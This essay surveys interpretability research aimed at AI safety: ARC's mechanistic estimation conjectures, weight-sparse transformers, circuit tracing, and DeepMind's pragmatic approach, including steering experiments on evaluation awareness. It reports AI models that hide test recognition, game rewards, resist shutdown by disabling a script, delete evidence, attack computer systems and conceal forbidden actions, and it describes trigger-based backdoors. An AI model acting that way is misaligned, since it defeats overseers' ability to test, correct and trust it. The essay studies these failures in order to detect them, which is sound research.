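This rule seems perverse for an ordinary program but makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer applies the same rule to every part of a network. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they are correlated in general.

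Neyman also gives a small example of how an explanation can improve an estimate. A circuit returns 1 if bits x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and bits x₂ and x₃ are both 1. If the bits are random, each condition holds a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats the conditions as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that the circuit returns 1. The true probability is 1/8, because both conditions depend on x₂. Given an explanation that includes this shared bit, the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

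### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP), is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. It says that every network architecture M has an estimator G that works for all possible parameters θ, given a suitable explanation π. The network takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and G has to estimate the average output over x. M stands for the whole system under study, including any catastrophe detector. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of parameters:

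|π| ≤ O(|θ|)

The notation O(…) means "at most some constant times". For every error tolerance ε, ARC then sets a limit on running time and a limit on error:

Time(G) ≤ O(Time(M_θ) / ε²)

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance of the output over x. The limit on time gives G about as much compute as running the network on 1/ε² inputs. The limit on error requires G to be as accurate as the average of those 1/ε² outputs. If ε is 0.01, G gets roughly the compute of 10,000 runs, and its mean squared error can be at most 1/10,000 of the variance. G must also be mechanistic, a condition ARC states only in words.

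In Neyman's first attempt at the principle, the network had no context, so π could contain the right answer for G to copy. Contexts prevent this because π has to be fixed before c is drawn, and there are usually far too many contexts for π to list an answer for each. G only has to be accurate on average over c, because some contexts could encode complicated programs that π doesn't explain.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some behaviour may have no structure to exploit. If the answer depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to check only 512 of them, sampling and mechanistic estimation will have similar errors. ARC hopes an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the MSP doesn't guarantee this.

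### Explaining a network while it trains

The MSP says that a good explanation exists, but an explanation is useless if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the random choices of training data, into parameters θ. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π, with

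Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T))

The limits on G stay the same, except that the error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts. Neyman pictures E running alongside training and adding to the explanation as the network develops structure.

This is the most exact statement so far of what it would mean for interpretability to scale in proportion to compute. It limits the compute used to find an explanation and specifies how accurate the resulting predictions must be. The hypothetical method in the earlier table would break that limit, because the compute it needed grew faster than training compute.

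If E takes as long as T, the alignment tax is 100%. Explaining a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train would take another 1.2 × 10²⁴. Neyman calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". But the formula allows any constant, so a tax of 10,000% would also satisfy it, and no company would accept that. Using the explanation takes more compute still, since each estimate can take as much as 1/ε² runs of the model.

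Theorists still have to design an estimator for each architecture. Winer suggests assigning transformers to one academic and Turing machines to another. But one estimator would work for every model with the same architecture, so the human labour wouldn't grow with model size. In that respect, the approach is more like convolution than Deep Blue's rules about rooks.

### Why good explanations might exist

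ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from mathematics. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. The reason need not be a proof, but it must make the fact unsurprising.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Take a circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, the chance of this would be about

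(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a thousand should do so, and the chance that none does is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture says that some reasonably fast checking algorithm can recognise such reasons. Every circuit with the property would have a reasonably short explanation that the checker accepts, while for 99% of random circuits the checker would accept no explanation. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false, so allowing occasional mistakes matters a great deal. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*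 (2025) proposes wide neural networks as another test case.

ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises a possible counterexample in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The Hadamard conjecture says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believed it, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to saying that the Hadamard conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the explanation. Matolcsi calls this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

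### What ARC's methods can do so far

ARC's best result is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. They estimated a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any of them.

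Their algorithm summarizes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, which include the mean, the variance and higher-order numbers that measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. It starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates how each layer changes them, using polynomials to approximate the nonlinear steps. After the last layer, it reads off the mean.

For networks of width n and fixed depth, sampling reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs time proportional to only n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities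 a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as N samples.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. The algorithm works because random networks stay close to a bell curve, so a few low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an explanation would have to identify them. ARC can't yet fully explain even the very small trained networks in its AlgZoo collection.

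Earlier experiments on trained networks were less successful. Hilton and Gabriel Wu estimated how often a rare token would be the top prediction of language models with one to four layers. They gave each method about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their best method based on the model's internals beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the event likely and then corrects for having favoured them. Importance sampling needs no explanation of the model, though Hilton argues that it would fail if the inputs that trigger the event were too hard to find.

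### Christiano's two bets

When Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, he described its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. An earlier ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, had already named finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

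The bet that matters for scaling is about how much compute it takes to find explanations. Christiano is encouraged by the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them, all by hand. He hopes that gradient descent, which finds much more complex behaviour in networks, can find the explanations too. The analogy is better evidence that explanations exist than that the compute needed to find them is limited. Mathematicians can notice a pattern in an afternoon and then need decades to explain it, whereas "train and explain" allows explanation to take only a constant factor more compute than training. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

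He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, handling real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He still considers this one of the best uses of his time, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC's approach fails, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

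Matolcsi gives the ambitious agenda about zero chance of working, and reports that ARC's staff usually said 10–20%. He admits that his number may sound overconfident, and adds that with so much at stake, any higher number would have obliged him to keep working at ARC, so the estimate is partly a decision about his career.

### "Mechanistic" has no definition

The MSP depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't defined. Without that word, the principle would be trivial, because sampling already meets the limits on time and error. Winer warns readers that they won't get a complete sense of the concept. He describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but deception could arise from how neurons interact, so the pieces have to be simple and independent of one another.

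ARC replies that its researchers agree enough in practice on what counts as "mechanistic" to guide their work. That is reasonable for now, since anyone can check without a settled definition whether a method beats sampling at equal compute, as Wu and colleagues did. But nobody can prove or refute the general principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

### Programs that hide how they work

Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's workings could be hidden this well in its weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes watching the training instead. Winer argues that the explainer can record each thing a model learns as the model learns it, even if nobody could extract it from the weights afterwards.

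This makes the method harder to use. Developers often build new products on a base model they trained earlier, and Matolcsi thought ARC might have to ask a company to train a new base model from scratch. The explanation may also be impossible to check. ARC accepts this, because the train-and-explain version guarantees accuracy on average over seeds if E runs as intended. But an outside auditor who received only the finished model and its explanation would have to trust whoever ran E.

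### Inputs from the real world

Wu and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their inputs. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of what people type into a chatbot, and Matolcsi considers this the point where ARC's plan is most likely to fail. His example is a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies outside the network, in American history, so the explainer has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if it could also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it would miss what ARC wants to detect.

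An explainer can also explain too much. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An explainer that looked for the deepest explanation might use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity. The compute needed for explanation would then lose the fixed relation to training compute that train and explain is supposed to guarantee. An earlier ARC overview proposed concentrating on behaviour that could be catastrophic, but Matolcsi knew of no good plan for doing so.

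A 2026 reply from ARC's side to Matolcsi's post says the plan has changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely computational. In 2025 its researchers might have accepted the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, but now they want to derive it. Only facts about the data would count as given, and the explainer would favor simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. This rule is much clearer than the old one, but it leaves more to explain, and ARC hasn't tested it yet.

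ARC would still learn facts about the data by sampling. Winer defends this by arguing that training has optimised the model, possibly to fool people, whereas nothing has optimised nature that way. That argument is getting weaker because AI systems now generate much of the text that other AI systems process. Filtering the data might help, but only if developers can recognise such text.

Rare combinations are even harder to estimate. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a model that turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts if the properties are independent, but in 2 of every 10,000 if they always coincide, which is 25 million times as often. The true rate depends on how people write, and the model's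 weights may contain no information about that. ARC held that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows". Matolcsi tried for a year to understand what that meant and says he still can't explain it.

He also describes a model that waits for a trigger nobody can produce in advance, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. The right factors would be so unlikely in any distribution testers can build that training against the estimated risk would hardly affect the model. Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept a distribution that testers can describe but not sample from, such as "all inputs that contain the correct factors". Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for this problem.

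### What counts as a catastrophe

Even a perfect estimator needs a precisely defined quantity to estimate. Winer says ARC needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, as better or worse, and calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. A catastrophe detector made of AI systems could serve as this function, but a model smarter than the detector might fool it, so ARC's approach still requires good oversight.

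One commenter on Christiano's post argued that no analysis of a network's weights could show whether its behaviour is aligned, because that also depends on facts outside the network. The commenter compared this to judging whether an employee did what the manager intended, which depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager misunderstood and how circumstances changed, not just on what is in the employee's head. Christiano replied that ARC is starting with computational questions that have exact meanings, and will then move on to things people can observe. For hidden facts, such as whether a diamond is really in a vault or only appears to be there on camera, he has ideas but "far from a complete story".

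He also explained how an unreadable explanation could be useful in the meantime. An estimator would give a chess program a lower probability of winning in games where it isn't trying to win, though it would never report that as the reason. In the same way, developers could estimate the probability that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it, which should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This fails if the model could also deceive the investigators. ARC's proposed remedy, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, but Winer writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work.

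## The case for full human understanding

ARC gave up on explanations that people can read. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on TopK autoencoders, argues for keeping them in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He wants people to fully understand how neural networks work, and he bases his case on how valuable full understanding would be. He doesn't claim that today's methods can achieve it for the largest models, and he admits that it may be impossible.

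### What understanding adds to testing

Tests may not distinguish a model with the aims its developers intended from a scheming one, which behaves well only until it gets a chance to pursue other aims. Gao compares testing to debugging a program by having it print a few values. Each run yields a little information, which can add up to a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows what is going on inside the program and tends to expose several wrong assumptions at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly says in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists.

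Gao also expects future AI systems to differ a lot from current ones, so he wants knowledge that carries over to them. Developers who know why an alignment method works can check whether those reasons still apply to a new kind of model. Without that knowledge, they can't tell when the method will stop working, and Gao compares them to someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until the fault disappears.

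The first of these arguments is stronger for finding a problem than for ruling one out. A small explanation could prove that a model is scheming if it covered the right part of the network, but proving that the model isn't scheming would take a nearly complete explanation.

Gao responds to the problem of scale by arguing that methods impractical for the largest models can teach researchers what more scalable methods should look for. Studying a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach them a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. A pattern that people discovered once and built into an algorithm would be like convolution, which has remained useful despite the bitter lesson.

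### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao's main example of such a method is his own team's. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron takes input from almost every number in a token's list. The researchers behind *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained networks with very few nonzero weights. This discourages a network from spreading one concept across many neurons. Training works as follows:

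1. The network starts out dense and learns to predict Python code.
2. After every update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight can return if a later update makes it large enough.
3. The share of weights that survive shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. A node that is off stays at its average activation whatever the input. An algorithm adjusts the switches to minimise

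task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

The constant c sets how much weight training gives to making the circuit smaller. A switch that jumps from off to on has no slope that training can use, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 86%.

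Circuits from sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with similar overall performance. The sparse-model circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. Gao contrasts such circuits with the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 26 whole attention heads with 64 channels each. He concedes that the comparison is awkward, because his team built a new network to be readable while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

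A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, even when the researchers used the whole network rather than the pruned circuit, and they had the same effect on dense models of similar ability. This is good support for Gao's claim that a compute-intensive method can help people understand ordinary networks, though it is only one weakness in one small skill.

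Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The parts of Nvidia's H100 chip that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip, but they run inefficiently on a sparse model's scattered weights. The researchers expect better software to help but think sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency. A sparse replacement for the hypothetical model that took 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, an alignment tax of roughly 10,000% to 100,000%.

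The method doesn't solve the labour problem either. The team spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits it interpreted by hand, which it had chosen because they looked simple. Making a network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability. But the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

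To learn about existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The team suggests training a sparse partner only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take less compute than explaining everything.

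Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, questioned whether the pruned circuits describe the model at all. Drori found smaller circuits in sparse models on two language tasks and, less clearly, on a third. But the pruning algorithm also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". That circuit had only about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. On a more sensible task, the full model gave the right pronoun in 81% of sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of its pruned circuits got almost none right because they followed a different rule. Pruning can therefore create a circuit the model doesn't use, through the choice of what to remove.

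Drori attributes the problem to pruning rather than sparse training, and may have made it worse by setting removed nodes to zero instead of their average. The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism because a prediction based on it held in the full network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests single weights instead of circuits. A substantial share of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed its checks, far more than in dense models.

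### Larger structure

Gao's plan depends on small and large networks having something in common. Olah had already given reasons to expect this in his 2023 essay. Features often come in families. For example, an image model may have detectors for the same shape at many angles, with connections that follow the same pattern. Some language models appear to have neurons for "token X in language Y". Suppose a model had features for 1,000 words in each of 50 languages. Labelling all 50,000 at six minutes each would take a person two and a half years of full-time work, but someone who spotted the family would have only one rule to learn.

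Olah also hopes to find larger parts within networks, comparable to an animal's organs, and features that recur from one network to the next. Each discovery would then make the next model easier to understand. Most of his evidence came from image models, and he admitted that superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models.

Olah also mentions Sutton's essay as an example of the complaint that scale has made elegant ideas unimportant. He disagrees, arguing that simple training produces beautiful structure, much as evolution does. This is a good reason to be curious about networks, but it doesn't address the argument about labour. If networks turn out to lack the larger structure he hopes for, Olah would accept having AI systems do the analysis, though he warns that interpretability might then fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

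### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's researchers worked on a large commercial model from the start and accepted less exact explanations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe their main tool, the cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, and in the cross-layer version a feature can also contribute to the output of every later MLP layer:

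a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the list of numbers available at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training penalises both errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

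Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that supply everything the transcoder missed, and they copy the original model's attention patterns. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. They graph these contributions and remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group related features by hand and test the result by suppressing features in the original model.

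In the question about the capital of Texas, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, as expected from the graph. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, alongside the two-step path through Texas.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The prompts were short, and Anthropic noted that the method would have to scale to the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning.

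The failures follow from what the researchers gave up. Claude correctly chose option B when asked what year the Second World War ended, but the graph didn't explain how it knew that 1945 was right. That step happened in attention, which the method copies without explaining. In another case, someone used scrambled spelling and random capitals to ask for a program to steal passwords. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes over the request were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since attackers often write prompts this way.

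A clear graph can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a few parallel single steps and still predict the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had seen something similar on one prompt, where separate transcoders for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features that the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues avoid the transcoder by tracing circuits through ordinary MLP neurons, which they found to be as sparse a basis as SAE features.

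### Amodei's timetable

In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, a scan that could reliably diagnose problems such as deception in even very advanced models. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei called the effort a race because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

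Anthropic has made some progress towards the nearer goal. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their descriptions of its activations showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team helped investigate such incidents afterwards, which is useful but falls well short of reliably detecting most problems. The longer forecast can't be settled before 2030.

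Lindsey also writes that full understanding used to be the team's main aim, but that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. The shift reflects urgency and doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. But the audit of Opus 4.6 used a learned interpreter rather than a complete account of the model's circuits, so Amodei's scan may become possible without the understanding Gao wants.

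### Whether full understanding is attainable

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could reach the goal, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Perhaps a person need not hold it all, and would only need to be able to answer any particular question given enough time to look up the relevant parts. The commenter replied that this still requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Even a strong but imperfect argument is hard to make, because other parts of a network can compensate when some are switched off, as happened when researchers switched off the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads also make an answer less likely while others make it more likely. The commenter also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if people settle for imperfect arguments.

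A defender of Gao's position answered that methods that take less work can achieve only so much. Developers use them to find a warning signal inside the model, then use that signal to improve the model, which rewards it for hiding the signal. Someone who understands the cause of a problem can fix that cause, and the understanding may also be harder for a model to evade. The defender thought there might still be time to gain this understanding, because powerful AI could be more than a few years away and AI systems could do much of the work. In this view, a research programme is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years with a lot of AI labour.

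This reply makes a good case for trying, but it doesn't explain how anyone could rule out hidden structure. It would also sacrifice part of what Olah wanted, since people would depend on AI systems to produce the analysis. The OpenAI team suggests a division of labour. It expects the circuits behind complex behaviour to be so large that people may need AI to understand them, but suspects that AI interpreters lack simple enough building blocks. Human researchers could supply those, which would make additional compute more useful.

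Physics might answer the commenter's point about hidden structure. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because they know when the motion of individual molecules stops mattering. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing the mathematics behind this, called renormalisation, which averages out fine detail in steps and tracks which quantities still matter at each larger scale. The goal is interpretability tools that do the same for features and guarantee a limit on the effect of whatever they leave out.

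Physicists can usually order details by distance or energy, which helps them choose a level of detail. Nobody yet knows the equivalent for a neural network, and existing interpretability tools don't provide one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders split the concept even more finely.

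## The case for partial understanding judged by tasks

Days before Gao published his defence of full understanding, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had stopped pursuing that goal. The team calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to abandon it, but thinks most researchers who join the field would achieve more by taking a safety problem that today's models already have and using whatever works on it. It would also judge attempts at full reverse-engineering by their results on such problems.

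Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already adopted a more modest goal by July 2025, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him. In Wiblin's summary, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by, as long as other techniques cover what is missed.

### From a safety goal to a task

The team recommends a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a goal that would make future AI safer, which the team calls a North Star. One example is stopping models from acting differently when people test them.
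2. Find a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. Here, researchers could take a model that already acts differently under test and try to stop it.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering vectors. Turn to complicated methods, or invent new ones, only when these fail.

A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers more confident about the goal. Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team wants them to set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then find a task that confirms what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

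The team followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. The model was solving a series of math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, and they never had to look at its activations. The explanation may not cover other models, since some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

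The team gives two main reasons for changing its approach. Models now do things worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested and gaming their rewards, which earlier models hardly did. Reverse-engineering has also made disappointing progress. Networks compensate when researchers remove parts, and models built to be readable show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. The team had cut back its own work on sparse autoencoders for similar reasons.

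It suggests that networks contain some clear structure, which drives most of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It allows for leaving the messy part unexplained or finding ways to limit its effect. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases applies here, because that tail could easily contain a dangerous exception.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's favourite example is a test Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. Ignoring the answers that mentioned testing wouldn't have solved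 the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

The researchers compared the model's activations near the beginning and end of the later stages of training. Using an SAE, they found that features for fake or fictional content had become more active on the test scenarios. They then chose 14 directions that might represent the model's recognition of tests. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one pair, they subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".

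They steered the model away from each direction in turn, at every token. Steering that is too weak has no effect and steering that is too strong makes the model write nonsense, so the researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error. They got these results:

| Scenarios | How often the unsteered model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour before steering | Misbehaviour after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
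| Invented temptations (100) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research (50) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first set, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. Ten random SAE features, applied as strongly as the chosen ones, caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to cause it.

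In one scenario, the model played a company assistant that had been leaking trade techniques to students. Normally it refused to delete the evidence, but it deleted the files when the researchers steered it away from the idea of being tested. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had influenced it. But the steered model also deleted the files without any written reasoning about whether it should, so steering may simply have made it think less carefully.

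Google DeepMind reports that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, although researchers had worked on SAEs for years partly in the hope of finding better directions. Nanda (2025) called the winning method "incredibly stupid" in a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The comparison wasn't well controlled, because Anthropic gave all the SAE features the same strength but scaled the contrast directions differently. In a separate set of longer tests, one SAE direction and one contrast direction each increased several types of bad behaviour. The safe conclusion is that the simple method did at least about as well as the SAE. The SAE also showed which features had grown during training, whereas a pair of prompts is useful only once someone knows what to contrast.

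The result is good evidence that a crude method can change safety-relevant behaviour in a very large model, but much weaker evidence about how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, and the scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training. A direction might also mix test recognition with something like ethical caution. Anthropic couldn't rule this out, but thought it less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

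Even the steered model misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time on the first set and over 40% on the sabotage set. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the new model's improvement.

The effect has been inconsistent in other models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that similar steering made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less but barely changed how often it misbehaved. Perhaps Opus behaves well whether or not it suspects a test, or perhaps it still suspected tests but mentioned them less. For the next version, Anthropic reported "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*).

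Results from outside Anthropic are mixed too. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test recognition didn't increase self-preservation in either of the two steered models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering a small Llama model changed its behaviour on three tasks in ways that random directions did not, but also modestly reduced its accuracy elsewhere.

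Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Giving up the goal that doesn't scale

The bitter-lesson objection is that people can explain a smaller share of each new model than of the one before. The pragmatic answer is to stop trying to explain a fixed share. In representation engineering, for example, the labour of writing contrasting prompts doesn't grow with model size.

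The compute is negligible. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, processing two prompts of 20 tokens each takes about 8 × 10¹² operations, less than a hundred-billionth of its training compute. Trying 14 directions on 100 scenarios of 5,000 tokens each would bring the total to about a millionth of the training compute.

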